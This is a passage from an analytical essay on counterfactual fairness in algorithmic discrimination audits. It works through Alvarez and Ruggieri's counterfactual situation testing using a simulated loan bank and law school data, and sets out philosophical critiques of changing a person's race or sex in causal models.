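Experts may also disagree about the model's structure. Russell and colleagues describe a university that chooses members of an honours programme by predicting which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether students need a job, and a job leaves less time to study. One expert might add a direct arrow from race to hours of study. Another might attribute more of a student's record to motivation and less to chance. A strict meritocrat might accept every arrow but refuse to adjust the hours a student actually worked.

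It is rarely possible to satisfy everyone exactly. Each model produces its own counterfactual record for each student, and a fair rule must give all of those records the same prediction. As the number of models grows, the only rules left are those that make the same prediction for everybody. Russell and colleagues therefore ask only for approximate fairness. Under each model, a prediction *f* must satisfy

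|f(x, a) − f(x′, a′)| ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ, where *x′* is the counterfactual record under that model. They train the predictor to be accurate while penalising it for breaking this limit.

They tested the method on two datasets, with two causal models for each. For the Black and white students in the same law school data, one model gave each grade and test score its own remainder, and the other used Kusner and colleagues' hidden "knowledge" variable. For defendants in Broward County, Florida, the two models included different causal arrows. They trained on 80% of each dataset and increased the penalty until the limit held for at least 95% of people under both models.

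For the law students, prediction errors grew as the researchers lowered ε. For the defendants, the predictors clearly beat a constant prediction even when δ was small, and their accuracy approached that of an unconstrained predictor as ε increased. So a designer who is unsure which of two models is right can still build a useful predictor that is roughly fair under both.

However, two models are a short list. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models and does not explain where to find them. The method also offers a compromise, which the designer of a new rule can use but an auditor cannot, because the auditor has to say whether the bank would have approved a particular loan.

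Russell and colleagues' warning against averaging over models also applies to audits. Suppose one expert estimates the complainant's salary penalty at 5,000 and another at 15,000. Her representative scores 218,500 under the first estimate and is refused, but scores 243,500 under the second and is approved. Averaging the two penalties gives 10,000 and a score of 231,000. The auditor would then report an approval without disclosing that the first expert's estimate leads to a refusal.

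### Bounds in place of a single record

An auditor can also work out the full range of answers that the data allow. In the simulation, the bank approved about 39% of women and 61% of men. If the women would have had the men's approval rate had they been men, then at least 22 of every 100 women (61 minus 39) were refused but would have been approved as men. That is 36% of the 61 women refused. At the other extreme, all 61 would have been approved as men, and the 39 women who were approved would have been refused as men. The true share of refused women who would have been approved as men could be anything from 36% to 100%.

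Assuming that no woman would have done worse as a man reduces this range to its minimum. This assumption is weaker than preserved rank, and it holds in the simulation because being a woman never raises salary or balance there. The bank in the simulation would have approved 376 of the refused women (36%) if they had been men. This share doesn't establish whether any particular woman would have been approved, so the complainant still has to show that she is among the 36%.

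Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2026) contrast their method, sequential transport, with 2025 work by Balakrishnan and coauthors, who characterise the whole set of counterfactuals compatible with the data without committing to one model. Sequential transport selects the member of that set that changes the person's record as little as possible. For a single attribute such as salary, this means preserving rank. Fernandes Machado and colleagues also cite a 2025 method by Ehyaei and coauthors that uses structural equations, where available, to narrow the choice. An auditor can explain a single record to a court more easily, but the set gives a better idea of how much depends on the selection.

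Statistical guarantees do not remove the ambiguity. Generali Lince and colleagues (2026) note that complete causal models are rarely available in practice. Their method needs only a way to infer a student's hidden ability from the student's record and sex. They prove that, with high probability, their predictor's unfairness stays below a limit that shrinks as the sample grows. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the limit halves when the sample is eight times as large.

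The proof assumes that the link between record and ability is known. If salary were the record, a woman earning 90,000 would be at about the 84th percentile of ability under the rank-preserving model and the 16th under the rank-reversing one. If an auditor chose the wrong link, a larger sample would make the answer more precise but would not correct the error.

### Representatives unlike anyone in the data

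The equations can also produce a man unlike any in the files. Suppose that no male applicant earns more than 150,000, and that the bank refuses a woman with a salary of 145,000 and a balance of 10,000. Her representative has a salary of 160,000 and a balance of 15,700. The auditor can put these figures into the bank's formula, which gives 238,500 points and an approval. If a committee made the decisions, the auditor would have to guess how it would treat such a man. A similar problem arises with real peers when the men's and women's records don't overlap. Transport methods avoid the problem by keeping the new record within the range of men's actual records.

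Alvarez and Ruggieri lean towards defending unusual representatives, because the law on indirect discrimination aims to change unequal conditions. In their account, a critic can call these representatives unreliable because they do not resemble the people in the dataset, and a defender can reply that the dataset reflects an unequal world, so it is a poor standard for a fairer one. If women have had few chances to build up savings, a record without that disadvantage may have to look unusual. Alvarez and Ruggieri still expect held-fixed comparisons to remain more popular, because these are easier to justify.

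*What Is Fairness?* (2022) takes the defender's idea further by proposing to train, evaluate and use the predictor in a fictitious world, whereas a counterfactually fair predictor still learns from real-world data. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), adds that counterfactual fairness does not guarantee fairness between groups, and treats this as a key difference between the two approaches.

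Treating the complainant as a man today and placing her in an equal world can lead to opposite decisions. As a man today, she would score 243,500 and the bank would approve her. But men's present salaries may be partly a result of women's exclusion from well-paid jobs, in which case equality would lower men's pay as well as raise women's. If the two groups met halfway, she would recover half of the 43,500 points she lost and score 221,750, and the bank would still refuse her.

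The critic's objection is strong when the auditor is asking about a man in today's world. The bank's equations lower women's salaries and balances but not men's, so the representative should resemble some real men. If he doesn't, either such men did not apply or the equations extend a pattern beyond the data that supported it. When the auditor is asking about an equal world, the defender is right that today's men are no longer a suitable check. But the complainant's case depends on whether she lost 7,000 or 8,000, which cannot be determined from an argument about equality.

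### Asking the parties to agree

Alvarez and Ruggieri propose that the parties and experts agree on a causal model. The two argue that after such an agreement, whether the model is the true one is secondary.

Courts often decide cases on facts that both sides accept, and the parties may not need to agree on an exact figure. If the bank and the complainant accept the rest of the equations and agree that the salary penalty is between 9,000 and 16,000, they can leave the exact amount open, because every figure in that range leads to an approval. A range of 5,000 to 16,000 would not settle the case, because some figures in it do not lead to an approval.

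Once both sides know the break-even point, the bank has no reason to accept a penalty above 7,600 and the complainant has no reason to accept a lower one. Agreement would be easier before a dispute begins. A regulator could, for instance, ask banks and consumer groups to agree on a model for loan applications in general. That would give people with no stake in a particular case some influence over it, but it would also apply the same figures to women whose losses differ.

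Agreement also does not make a model accurate. If the parties settle on a penalty of 10,000 and the complainant actually lost 6,000, the auditor will report that the bank would have approved her as a man, when in fact she would have scored 221,000 and been refused. The parties may accept that error, but it would mislead a regulator who used the finding to judge the bank's treatment of other women.

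If the parties cannot agree on a model, an alternative that Álvarez and Ruggieri mention is to learn it from data with the help of background knowledge. The data alone may not be enough, since no algorithm could choose between the rank-preserving and the rank-reversing model from salary figures. They acknowledge that the choice between competing models can affect whether any evidence of discrimination appears. In that case, the auditor can report the result under each side's model, along with the assumption on which the models differ. The judge can then hear evidence on that assumption, such as what the complainant's male colleagues earned at the start of their careers.

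### The assumptions behind a matched peer

Álvarez and Ruggieri argue that a matched peer is a counterfactual stand-in too, which is their reply to a bank that might cite this uncertainty as a reason to go back to matched peers. Choosing a man with the complainant's salary and balance, like Mike in Clara's case, sets the adjustment at zero, and an auditor has to justify zero as much as 15,000. If the auditor is confident that the penalty is between 5,000 and 15,000 but can't say where, an adjustment of 8,000 would produce a smaller error than zero.

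Álvarez and Ruggieri add that choosing a distance measure between records can be as contentious as choosing a causal model. With a causal model, the parties can at least argue about what the complainant would have earned, which is a more definite question than who resembles her. This advantage is partial, because an auditor who then looks for real men similar to the representative also needs a distance measure.

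The reply does not apply if a matched peer is used only as evidence of how the bank treated someone with the same record. But the bank's formula ignores sex, so a man with exactly the complainant's record would get the same result. A matched peer therefore cannot help her, and she has to defend an estimate of how much her sex has disadvantaged her.

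## Real people who resemble the counterfactual, and how the results change

An auditor can run a counterfactual representative through the bank's formula, but if a committee judges the files, there is no real decision about the representative to use. Suppose a committee of professors, not a paper count, had decided Clara's case. If they agreed to vote on an invented man with 18 papers, they would know the vote was a test.

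Alvarez and Ruggieri designed *counterfactual situation testing* (CST) to avoid this difficulty. The auditor constructs the representative as before, then searches the decision dataset for real men who resemble him. Clara's comparators would be men with about 18 papers, such as Vincent, and the committee has already made decisions about them.

### The procedure

CST has four steps:

1. Construct the complainant's representative from a structural causal model.
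2. Find the *k* women whose records are closest to the complainant's.
3. Find the *k* men whose records are closest to the representative's, using the same distance.
4. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's, and flag the case if the difference is greater than the tolerated difference τ.

Ordinary situation testing differs only in the third step, where it looks for men close to the complainant herself. Both methods use the same women in the comparison.

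The representative of the bank's complainant has a salary of 95,000 and a balance of 29,700, which puts him 18,500 points above the threshold of 225,000. Every man within a Gower distance of 0.046 from him, calculated with the spans used earlier, also scores above the threshold. Suppose the files contain 15 such men, and the 15 women nearest the complainant all score about 200,000. The bank refused all the women and none of the men, so the difference in refusal rates is 1. Ordinary situation testing would compare the same women with men who also score about 200,000. The bank refused those men too, so the difference would be 0.

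The method has two versions. One counts only the neighbours, and the other adds the complainant to the women and her representative to the men, so each rate is out of *k* + 1. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume the auditor can run the decision model, but only the second version requires this, because it needs a decision on the representative. An auditor could therefore apply the first version to a committee's records, although Alvarez and Ruggieri have tried it only on formulas.

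Using real men has some of the same problems as using matched peers. The man nearest to the representative might have 30 papers, and the committee may have known things about him that the dataset omits.

### A confidence interval for one complaint

A difference between two small groups may be due to chance. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore calculate a confidence interval, which starts at

Δp − z √([p_c(1 − p_c) + p_t(1 − p_t)] / k)

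and has no upper limit. As before, *p_c* and *p_t* are the refusal rates among the women and the men, and Δp is the difference. For a confidence level of 95%, *z* is 1.645. The result is statistically significant if τ, which is usually zero, lies below the start of the interval.

Suppose the bank refused eight of the ten women and five of the ten men, a difference of 0.3. The interval starts at about −0.03, so the result is not significant. With the same rates in groups of 30, the interval starts at about 0.11, so the result is significant.

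The formula works badly in the cases that look clearest, where a refusal rate is 0 or 1, because p(1 − p) is then zero and that group adds nothing to the width of the interval. In one case from the loan study, the bank refused everyone in the women's group and nobody in the men's, and the published two-sided interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00. The formula would give the same interval for one refused woman and one approved man. Even 15 refusals out of 15 do not establish a refusal rate of exactly 100%, since a true rate of 82% would produce that result about one time in twenty.

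The interval can also be too narrow when only one rate is extreme. Suppose the bank refused all 15 women and 12 of the 15 men. The interval then starts at 0.03, so the result counts as significant. But if the three approvals were assigned at random among the 30 applicants, all three would go to men about 11% of the time. Alvarez and Ruggieri refer readers to exact methods for small samples but use the simpler formula for their own results.

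More seriously, the interval leaves out any error in the causal model, because the formula treats the representative's record as known. If the model assumes a salary penalty of 15,000, the bank approves the men close to the complainant's representative, but if it assumes 5,000, the bank refuses the men close to him. If each group is unanimous, the interval has zero width in both cases, at 1 for the larger penalty and at 0 for the smaller. The size of the penalty therefore decides her case, but neither interval reflects any uncertainty about that size. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that earlier work on uncertainty, by Kilbertus and colleagues and by Russell and colleagues, dealt with the causal model, while theirs deals with the comparison of decisions.

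It is also unclear what kind of chance the interval measures. Its formula suits repeated trials with the same probability of success, such as coin tosses, but neighbours are different people with different records. The bank's formula always gives the same answer for the same record, so it approves some neighbours and refuses others only because their records differ. The interval makes more sense for a committee, but even there it mixes the committee's inconsistency with real differences between the files.

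Increasing *k* narrows the interval by adding people who are less like the complainant or her representative. In the loan study, the bank refused 376 women whose representatives it would have approved. Based on the surrounding groups, this result was significant for 241 of them at *k* = 15 and for 352 at *k* = 250, although the women and their representatives were the same. Alvarez and Ruggieri expect all 376 results to become significant if *k* is large enough.

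Finally, the study tests every woman in the dataset. With an error rate of 5%, testing 1,712 women could produce about 86 false alarms even if there were no discrimination. The real number might be lower, because a false alarm is impossible where the bank made the same decision about everyone nearby. Alvarez and Ruggieri set a stricter standard when they test one person for both sex and race discrimination, but they don't adjust for the number of people they test. Applying the same correction to 1,712 women would raise *z* from 1.645 to about 4. An auditor who searches the whole dataset for promising cases needs this correction, but a woman who complains before anyone has looked at the data does not.

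### Flagged cases in which the decision would not change

Counterfactual fairness compares the complainant's decision only with her representative's. CST also uses the decisions for people similar to each of them, so it can flag discrimination against a woman even if the bank would have made the same decision had she been a man.

A woman with a salary of 75,000 and a balance of 21,000 scores 180,000 points, and the bank refuses her a loan. Her representative has a salary of 90,000 and a balance of 26,700, which gives 223,500 points, so the bank refuses him too. But a man with the representative's salary and a balance of 27,100 scores 225,500 and gets the loan. If four of the 15 men nearest the representative are just above the threshold, and the bank refused the other 11 and all 15 of the nearest women, the difference in refusal rates is 1 − 11/15 = 0.27, which is statistically significant.

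Alvarez and Ruggieri see this as a strength of the method, and doubt that the representative's refusal disproves the claim in such a borderline case. But if the equations are right, this woman would have been 1,500 points short as a man. The four men got their loans because they had more money than her representative, which is again the problem of inexact matching. Their success is a useful warning only if the representative's record might be slightly wrong. The auditor can give that warning more directly by reporting that a salary penalty above 15,600, instead of 15,000, would have led to an approval.

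Alvarez and Ruggieri list five women whom CST flags at *k* = 15 although their cases satisfy counterfactual fairness. In each case, the bank refused no one in the men's group, which includes the woman's counterfactual representative. Since the bank approved the representative and the case satisfies counterfactual fairness, it must have approved the woman too. CST flagged her because the bank had refused between one and 12 of the women near her.

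The method calculates a difference for everyone in the protected group, whatever decision they received. This may help in a search for patterns, but a woman who got her loan has no refusal to complain about, so an auditor counting potential complainants should leave her out.

### The loan study

Of the bank's 5,000 simulated applicants, 1,712 are women. The representatives constructed for them pass a basic check that Alvarez and Ruggieri reported in the 2023 version of their paper. The bank refused 60.9% of the women but would have refused only 38.7% of their representatives, close to the 39.2% of men it refused. Those last two figures should be similar if the effect of sex is the only relevant difference between the groups. The check does not show that each woman has the right representative, since a model that reversed everyone's rank could also pass it.

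The number of women flagged depends heavily on the method:

| | k = 15 | k = 30 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Situation testing** | 55 | 65 | 84 | 107 | 204 |
| **CST, neighbours only** | 288 | 313 | 342 | 395 | 534 |
| **CST, including complainant and representative** | 420 | 434 | 453 | 480 | 557 |
| **Complainant refused, representative approved** | 376 | 376 | 376 | 376 | 376 |

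The last row does not change because it involves no neighbours. All 55 women whom situation testing flagged at *k* = 15 are also among the 288 in the second row, so CST added 233 women. The average records of the people in each comparison, converted here into points under the bank's formula, show why:

| | Women near the complainant | Men near the complainant | Men near the representative |
|---|---|---|---|
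| **55 women flagged by both methods** | 224,837 points, 59% refused | 227,919 points, 15% refused | 257,276 points, none refused |
| **233 women flagged by CST alone** | 210,003 points, 92% refused | 209,862 points, 99% refused | 240,284 points, 5% refused |

The first row shows the inexact matching described earlier, where the matched men are slightly richer and just above the threshold. In the second row, both groups near the complainant are well below the threshold, and the bank refused almost everyone. CST found a difference there because it searched among men with about 30,000 more points.

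Alvarez and Ruggieri also looked for women whom the bank seemed to favour, meaning that it refused fewer of the neighbouring women than of the neighbouring men. Situation testing flagged 45 women as favoured and 55 as disadvantaged at *k* = 15, and 118 as favoured and 107 as disadvantaged at *k* = 100. CST found no favoured women at any value of *k*. Alvarez and Ruggieri take this as a reason to doubt that held-fixed comparisons are suitable for detecting favourable treatment. A simpler explanation is that the nearest men are sometimes slightly richer than the nearest women and sometimes slightly poorer, so errors from inexact matching go in both directions.

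CST's own counts still contain errors. Because the bank uses a formula, we can compare them with the 376 women who, according to the same constructed records, would have been approved as men. At *k* = 15, the neighbours-only version flagged 288 women, including the five who already had their loans, so it missed at least 93 of the 376. For one of the missed women, the bank would have approved the representative but refused all 15 men nearest to him. At *k* = 250, the same version flagged 534 women, at least 158 of whom would not have gone from refusal to approval.

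Adding the complainant and her representative to the groups recovers the missed women, but often because of a single decision. At *k* = 30, this version flagged 434 women. When Alvarez and Ruggieri raised the tolerated difference from 0 to 0.05, the number fell to 309. One decision out of 31 makes a difference of about 0.03, so the other 125 women had been flagged because of one decision. At *k* = 15, the number stayed at 420, because one decision out of 16 makes a difference of 0.06, which still exceeds the new limit. An auditor who can run the formula and trusts the representative can answer the question from that one decision, and the neighbours add little.

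The figure of 376 is an estimate. In the simulation, every woman's salary loss is a multiple of 1,500. In the example that opens the paper, the woman earns 35,000 and her representative earns 50,796, a difference of 15,796, which is not a multiple of 1,500. Alvarez and Ruggieri therefore appear to have added back an estimated average instead of the amount each woman actually lost, so a few women close to the break-even point may be on the wrong side of it.

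The bank would refuse both the woman in that example and her representative, so her case shows how the method constructs a comparator but is not an example of the discrimination it detects.

### The law school study

The second study applies an invented admissions rule to the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used. Of the 21,790 people in the data, 43.8% were women and 16.1% were non-white. Alvarez and Ruggieri admit an applicant if

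0.6 × undergraduate grade average + 0.4 × admission test score > 20.8.

The cutoff is based on the median grades and test scores of entrants to Yale's law school. The rule does not use sex or race, and it admits 505 applicants, or 2.3%. It admits 1.88% of women compared with 2.65% of men, and 0.94% of non-white applicants compared with 2.58% of white applicants. No law school made these decisions, so the results are not evidence about admissions at Yale or anywhere else.

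Álvarez and Ruggieri used the same data and rule in *Mutatis Mutandis*, with some other values of *k*. Combining the two papers gives these counts, all for the version of CST that uses only neighbours:

| | k = 15 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 250 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race, situation testing** | 33 | 40 | 61 | 64 | 78 | 108 |
| **Race, CST** | 256 | 296 | 337 | 400 | 503 | 605 |
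| **Sex, situation testing** | 77 | 117 | 229 | 258 | 484 | 492 |
| **Sex, CST** | 78 | 106 | 253 | 296 | 493 | 605 |

At *k* = 50, CST flagged 337 non-white applicants and situation testing flagged 61. *Mutatis Mutandis* describes this as almost a tripling, but the counts differ by a factor of 5.5.

For sex, the two methods gave similar results. At *k* = 50, CST flagged 253 women and situation testing flagged 229, but at *k* = 25 situation testing flagged more, 117 against 106. Situation testing also found more statistically significant cases at *k* = 15 (57 against 43) and *k* = 250 (366 against 341). The claim that CST finds more discrimination therefore holds for race in this study, but not always for sex.

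Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested non-white women in two ways. At *k* = 50, separate tests for sex and race both flagged the same 20 women, while a single test that treated non-white women as their own group flagged 148. They conclude that separate tests can miss discrimination against people who belong to both groups, although part of the difference arises because the single test uses different representatives and a wider comparison group.

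### An adjusted comparison as a lower cutoff

A short calculation explains most of these differences. Suppose a decision-maker adds up an applicant's attributes with fixed weights and approves anyone whose score *s* is above a cutoff *c*. Suppose also that belonging to the protected group changes each attribute by a fixed amount. The representative's score is then

s + S,

where *S* is the total effect on the score of undoing those changes. It is the same for everyone in the group. The decision-maker would approve the representative if s + S > c, which is the same as

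s > c − S.

An adjusted comparison therefore has the same effect as lowering the cutoff for the protected group. It supports the claim of every refused applicant who scored above *c* − *S* but no higher than *c*.

At the bank, *S* is 43,500 points, so the lower cutoff is 225,000 − 43,500 = 181,500. The original complainant, who scores 200,000, has a case, but the woman who scores 180,000 does not. In a held-fixed comparison, *S* is zero, so no refused woman has a case. CST's neighbours blur both ends of the range from 181,500 to 225,000, so CST misses some women inside it and flags some outside it.

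For the law school, we can calculate *S* from the coefficients that Álvarez and Ruggieri published. They estimated that being non-white lowers the grade average by 0.22 and the test score by 4.64. Being a woman raises the grade average by 0.13 and lowers the test score by 0.61. Their published equation puts the test score inside an exponential, but its intercept of 37.8 makes sense only as a score on a 48-point test, so the calculation treats the equation as linear. Undoing the effects gives

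race: 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 4.64 = 1.99

sex: 0.6 × (−0.13) + 0.4 × 0.61 = 0.17.

The adjusted comparison thus lowers the cutoff from 20.8 to 18.81 for non-white applicants and to 20.63 for women. The adjustment for race equals about five points on the admission test, and the one for sex less than half a point. A woman's male representative has almost the same record as she does, so both methods find many of the same men. Small differences between neighbours then determine whether one method flags a few more women than the other. Under the model, only 56 refused women would have been admitted as men, far fewer than the 229 or 253 whom the two methods flagged at *k* = 50.

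### Checking the size of the adjustment

In the loan study, the bank would have refused the women's representatives about as often as it refused real men. At the law school, the rule admitted 1.88% of women, and the 56 additional women would raise this to about 2.5%, close to the men's 2.65%.

The adjustment for race does much worse. The rule admitted about 33 of the 3,508 non-white applicants and would have admitted another 231 as white applicants. The total of 264 is 7.5%, almost three times the rate for real white applicants. The average gap in test scores is probably too large an adjustment for people near the top, though the result could be right if the non-white applicants were an exceptionally strong group. The maximum test score is 48, so adding 4.64 points gives an impossible score to the representative of anyone who scored above 43.36.

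Using real people as comparators does not correct this, because the auditor still selects them by their similarity to an impossible record. If a representative has a test score of 49, the closest white applicants will tend to be near the top of the scale, and the rule admits most of them.

Matching ranks would turn far fewer refusals into admissions. If each non-white applicant kept the same rank on the total score among white applicants, the rule would admit 2.58% of non-white applicants, or about 90 people. That is fewer than 60 additional admissions. The published model gives 231, about four times as many, although both approaches adjust for race.

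### What a higher count means

An auditor can always get more cases by assuming a larger effect. If the auditor raised the assumed salary penalty at the bank from 15,000 to 30,000, *S* would rise from 43,500 to 81,000 and the lower cutoff would fall to 144,000, so many more refused women would have a case. If the true penalty were 15,000, those extra cases would all be mistakes.

Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that using CST where bias is already suspected can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They reply that the bank can still justify its use of salary and balance, and that a biased dataset does not guarantee a finding of discrimination, because the result also depends on how much weight the rule gives to the affected attributes. The law school data support the second point. If the school had looked only at grades, the adjustment would have lowered the grades of women's representatives,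 and no refused woman would have had a case under the model.

For race, the 61 cases from situation testing and the 337 from CST therefore measure different things. Situation testing checks whether the school treated non-white applicants worse than white applicants with similar grades and test scores. Under this rule it did not, so the 61 cases are matching errors. CST checks whether the school would have admitted these applicants with the grades and scores they would have had if they were white. Its larger count does not make it more accurate, and how many of the 337 have a good claim depends on whether 1.99 points is the right adjustment for them.

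## What it means to change only a person's sex or race

The 1.99 points are meant to measure how much being non-white disadvantaged each law school applicant. The figure makes sense only if race is distinct from grades and test scores, so that an auditor can change an applicant's race and work out what would happen to the grades and scores. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, denies that race can be separated in this way. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 although he has no collateral, credit or identification.

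The sketch looks like an ideal discrimination test, because the same man gets different treatment when his colour changes. In the standard notation, the effect of a treatment on a person *u* is

Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it, where everything else about *u* stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that the shop discriminated. She does not accept that this subtraction is what makes it discrimination.

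### Kohler-Hausmann's argument

Her argument has five steps:

1. Race is a position in society, not a trait of the body.
2. That position shapes a person's other attributes.
3. It also shapes how other people read those attributes.
4. Nobody could therefore be the same person with a different race, unless "race" means only skin colour or some other outward sign.
5. The effect of an outward sign alone leaves out what makes discrimination wrong.

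The argument starts from the social constructivist view of race, which, according to Kohler-Hausmann, most academics and judges say they hold. On this view, slavery, immigration laws, and segregated schools and housing turned physical features such as skin colour, which would otherwise matter no more than freckles, into signs of a person's standing.

The second step is that a white version of a Black adult would have had a different life, because race affects medical care before birth and later where a person lives and goes to school. Kohler-Hausmann compares imagining a change in race alone to asking how many people would have taken the Washington Metro on 20 January 2017 if the inauguration had been Hillary Clinton's instead of Donald Trump's. We cannot swap the ceremony without also changing the election that led to it.

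Suppose a researcher wants to give a Black and a white job applicant the same education and puts a high school diploma on both CVs. Schools in Black and white neighbourhoods differ greatly in average quality, and an employer who knows this may value the two diplomas differently. Naming the same mostly white school on both CVs doesn't solve the problem, because the employer may then make other assumptions about why the Black applicant went there.

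According to the fourth step, researchers who claim to have changed only race can have changed only a sign of it. The fifth step concerns why that change should matter. Refusing to hire people with freckles is irrational and perhaps unkind, but no country needs a law against it. Kohler-Hausmann calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for words such as "coward" that both describe and judge. To call a refusal discriminatory, we have to know what position a group occupies and have a view about what its members are owed.

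She still thinks experiments with paired applicants give good evidence when most people already agree that two applicants with those CVs should get the same answer. If people don't agree, the experiment cannot settle whether employers discriminated. In one of her examples, a man and a woman with identical CVs apply for jobs wearing identical skirts. If employers hire the man less often, whether this is sex discrimination depends on what we think a workplace may expect men and women to wear.

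### What the argument does to a held-fixed comparison

The first three steps are hard to dispute, and the second weakens the held-fixed comparison. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, argues that Judea Pearl, whose structural equations auditors use to construct representatives, makes the same mistake. Pearl wrote that an employment discrimination case depends on whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee's race had been different and everything else the same. For a law school applicant, "everything else" includes a test score that her schooling affected.

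Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, extend the objection to counterfactual fairness. They consider three views of race: that it is biological, that it does not exist, and that it is socially constructed. They argue that only the biological view allows a programmer to change a person's race and nothing else about them, and scientists have abandoned that view.

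However, Kasirzadeh and Smart describe the test as keeping all of a person's other features the same, which Kusner and colleagues' procedure does not do. When the auditor changes the complainant's sex, her salary and balance change too, and only her remainders stay fixed. The objection therefore applies to Mike, who has Clara's 12 papers, but not to Vincent, who has 18. Kasirzadeh and Smart come closer to the real difficulty when they ask how anyone knows which features do not depend on race.

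Kasirzadeh and Smart also point to a problem in the philosophy of counterfactuals. On a theory associated with David Lewis, "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have got the loan" is true if she gets it in the possible worlds most like ours where she isn't Latina. But the most similar world might be one where a white Nora has her present salary, or one where she has the same abilities and a higher salary. Lewis's rules for ranking worlds, such as avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, don't help us choose between the two. An auditor who picks a comparator has to make this choice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend stating it, along with the view of race behind it.

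Some statisticians reject race as a cause simply because no experimenter can assign it. Kohler-Hausmann does not rely on this argument, and Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, argues that it rests on two false premises. Marcellesi adds that we cannot explain racial discrimination unless race is a cause. Kohler-Hausmann's answer compares race to fragility. When we say that a glass broke because it was fragile, we refer to what the glass is made of, not to an earlier event. She thinks that "because of race" works in the same way, by referring to the social relations that make up race.

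### Sex and the attributes that make it up

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) apply this idea to causal diagrams. A researcher who draws an arrow from sex to choice of department assumes *modularity*, which means that one mechanism can be changed while the others stay as they were. They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, so changing them changes sex itself.

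They illustrate this with religion. Suppose a diagram has an arrow from "Catholic" to attending Mass on Sundays, and a researcher redirects it so that all Catholics go to synagogue on Saturdays. Under modularity, "Catholic" would still mean what it means now and would still lead to infant baptism and belief in the Pope's infallibility. That is absurd, because these practices and beliefs make up Catholicism, so changing them changes what "Catholic" means, just as a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water.

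At Berkeley, the standard analysis holds the department fixed and treats any remaining gap in admissions as the direct effect of sex. But women avoided certain departments partly because people regarded those subjects as male, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann count such associations among the things that make sex matter. The bank's equation, salary = U₁ − 15,000 × A, similarly treats sex as something that exists first and then lowers pay. If lower pay is part of what it means to be a woman in that economy, the equation is wrong to separate the two.

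This objection is weaker against a single complaint than against a question about a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that someone who never goes to Mass can still be a Catholic, and that we can easily describe such a person to an employer, but they reject drawing conclusions about the category from such cases. The bank's complainant asks about one more man in a society where women still earn less, so what it means to be a man or a woman would stay the same. The objection applies more strongly to asking how Berkeley would treat women if as many women as men applied in mathematics, because mathematics might then no longer seem male.

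Even for one person, the remainder is a problem because the auditor assumes that *U₁* would have been the same if the complainant had been a man. *U₁* might reflect education and experience, which sex can affect. The auditor could give education its own equation, but would then face the same question about whatever was left in the remainder. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, repeating this process never produces a person without a sex, to whom the equations could then assign one.

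### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

In 2011, James Greiner and Donald Rubin suggested avoiding these difficulties by changing what the decision-maker believes the applicant's race to be, rather than the race itself. In a lending study, the loan officer is then the subject of the experiment, and the treatment occurs when the officer learns the applicant's race. The applicant's salary and schooling are already settled by then, so the researcher can hold them fixed without removing part of the effect.

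The timing also determines what the researcher must not hold fixed. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit over a sheriff's office in North Carolina, in which an expert analysed 20,059 forms deputies filled in after traffic stops. The judge objected that the expert had not controlled for factors such as the driver's attitude. But deputies judge a driver's attitude after they have seen the driver, so their perception of race may affect that judgement. Controlling for attitude could hide the discrimination the expert was looking for.

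This approach works for a loan officer who sees the applicant, but it doesn't help the bank's complainant, because the bank's rule is blind to sex and nobody's perception of her sex plays any part in the refusal. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their method depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider" from responsibility for earlier events, and her complaint is about earlier events. The approach also requires a moment before the decision-maker knows the race of the people concerned. Police chiefs who send officers to different neighbourhoods have no such moment because, as Kohler-Hausmann points out, they always know who lives there.

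A further objection concerns what a perception of race contains. Studies of whether prosecutors charge people after an arrest usually try to estimate

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where *D* is the race the prosecutor perceives (Black or white), *X* is the rest of the file, *Y* is the decision to charge and *E* is the average over all files. The formula treats *D* and *X* as separate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that prosecutors read the rest of the file in the light of race. Suppose two arrestees have no earlier arrests. A prosecutor who believes that Black people run a higher risk of arrest may find a clean record surprising for the Black arrestee and ordinary for the white one. The records match on paper, but the prosecutor does not learn the same thing from them.

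Psychological research supports the view that perceptions of race and of other characteristics influence each other. In one experiment, people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as white if the person wore high-status clothes.

This undermines the claim that an experiment has isolated race, but not its result. If prosecutors charge more people when the files describe them as Black, the description caused the additional charges, whatever associations it brought to mind. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that a researcher needs a view about which associations a prosecutor may act on before calling the result discrimination. They do not say that such tests are misguided. Suppose prosecutors charged white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of earlier arrests. Someone who thinks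 prosecutors should allow for the heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods would not regard this as discrimination against white people. The same person would not be reassured by equal charging rates, which Gaebler and colleagues took as evidence that perceived race had limited effects in the district they studied.

Kasirzadeh and Smart seem to go too far in rejecting the appeal to perception altogether because people disagree about what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She can study how people react to a woman in a pointed hat without believing in witches herself, but she has to find out what they infer from the hat. A researcher who changes the name on a CV can do the same by asking employers what they assume about the applicant.

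### Changing one element at a time

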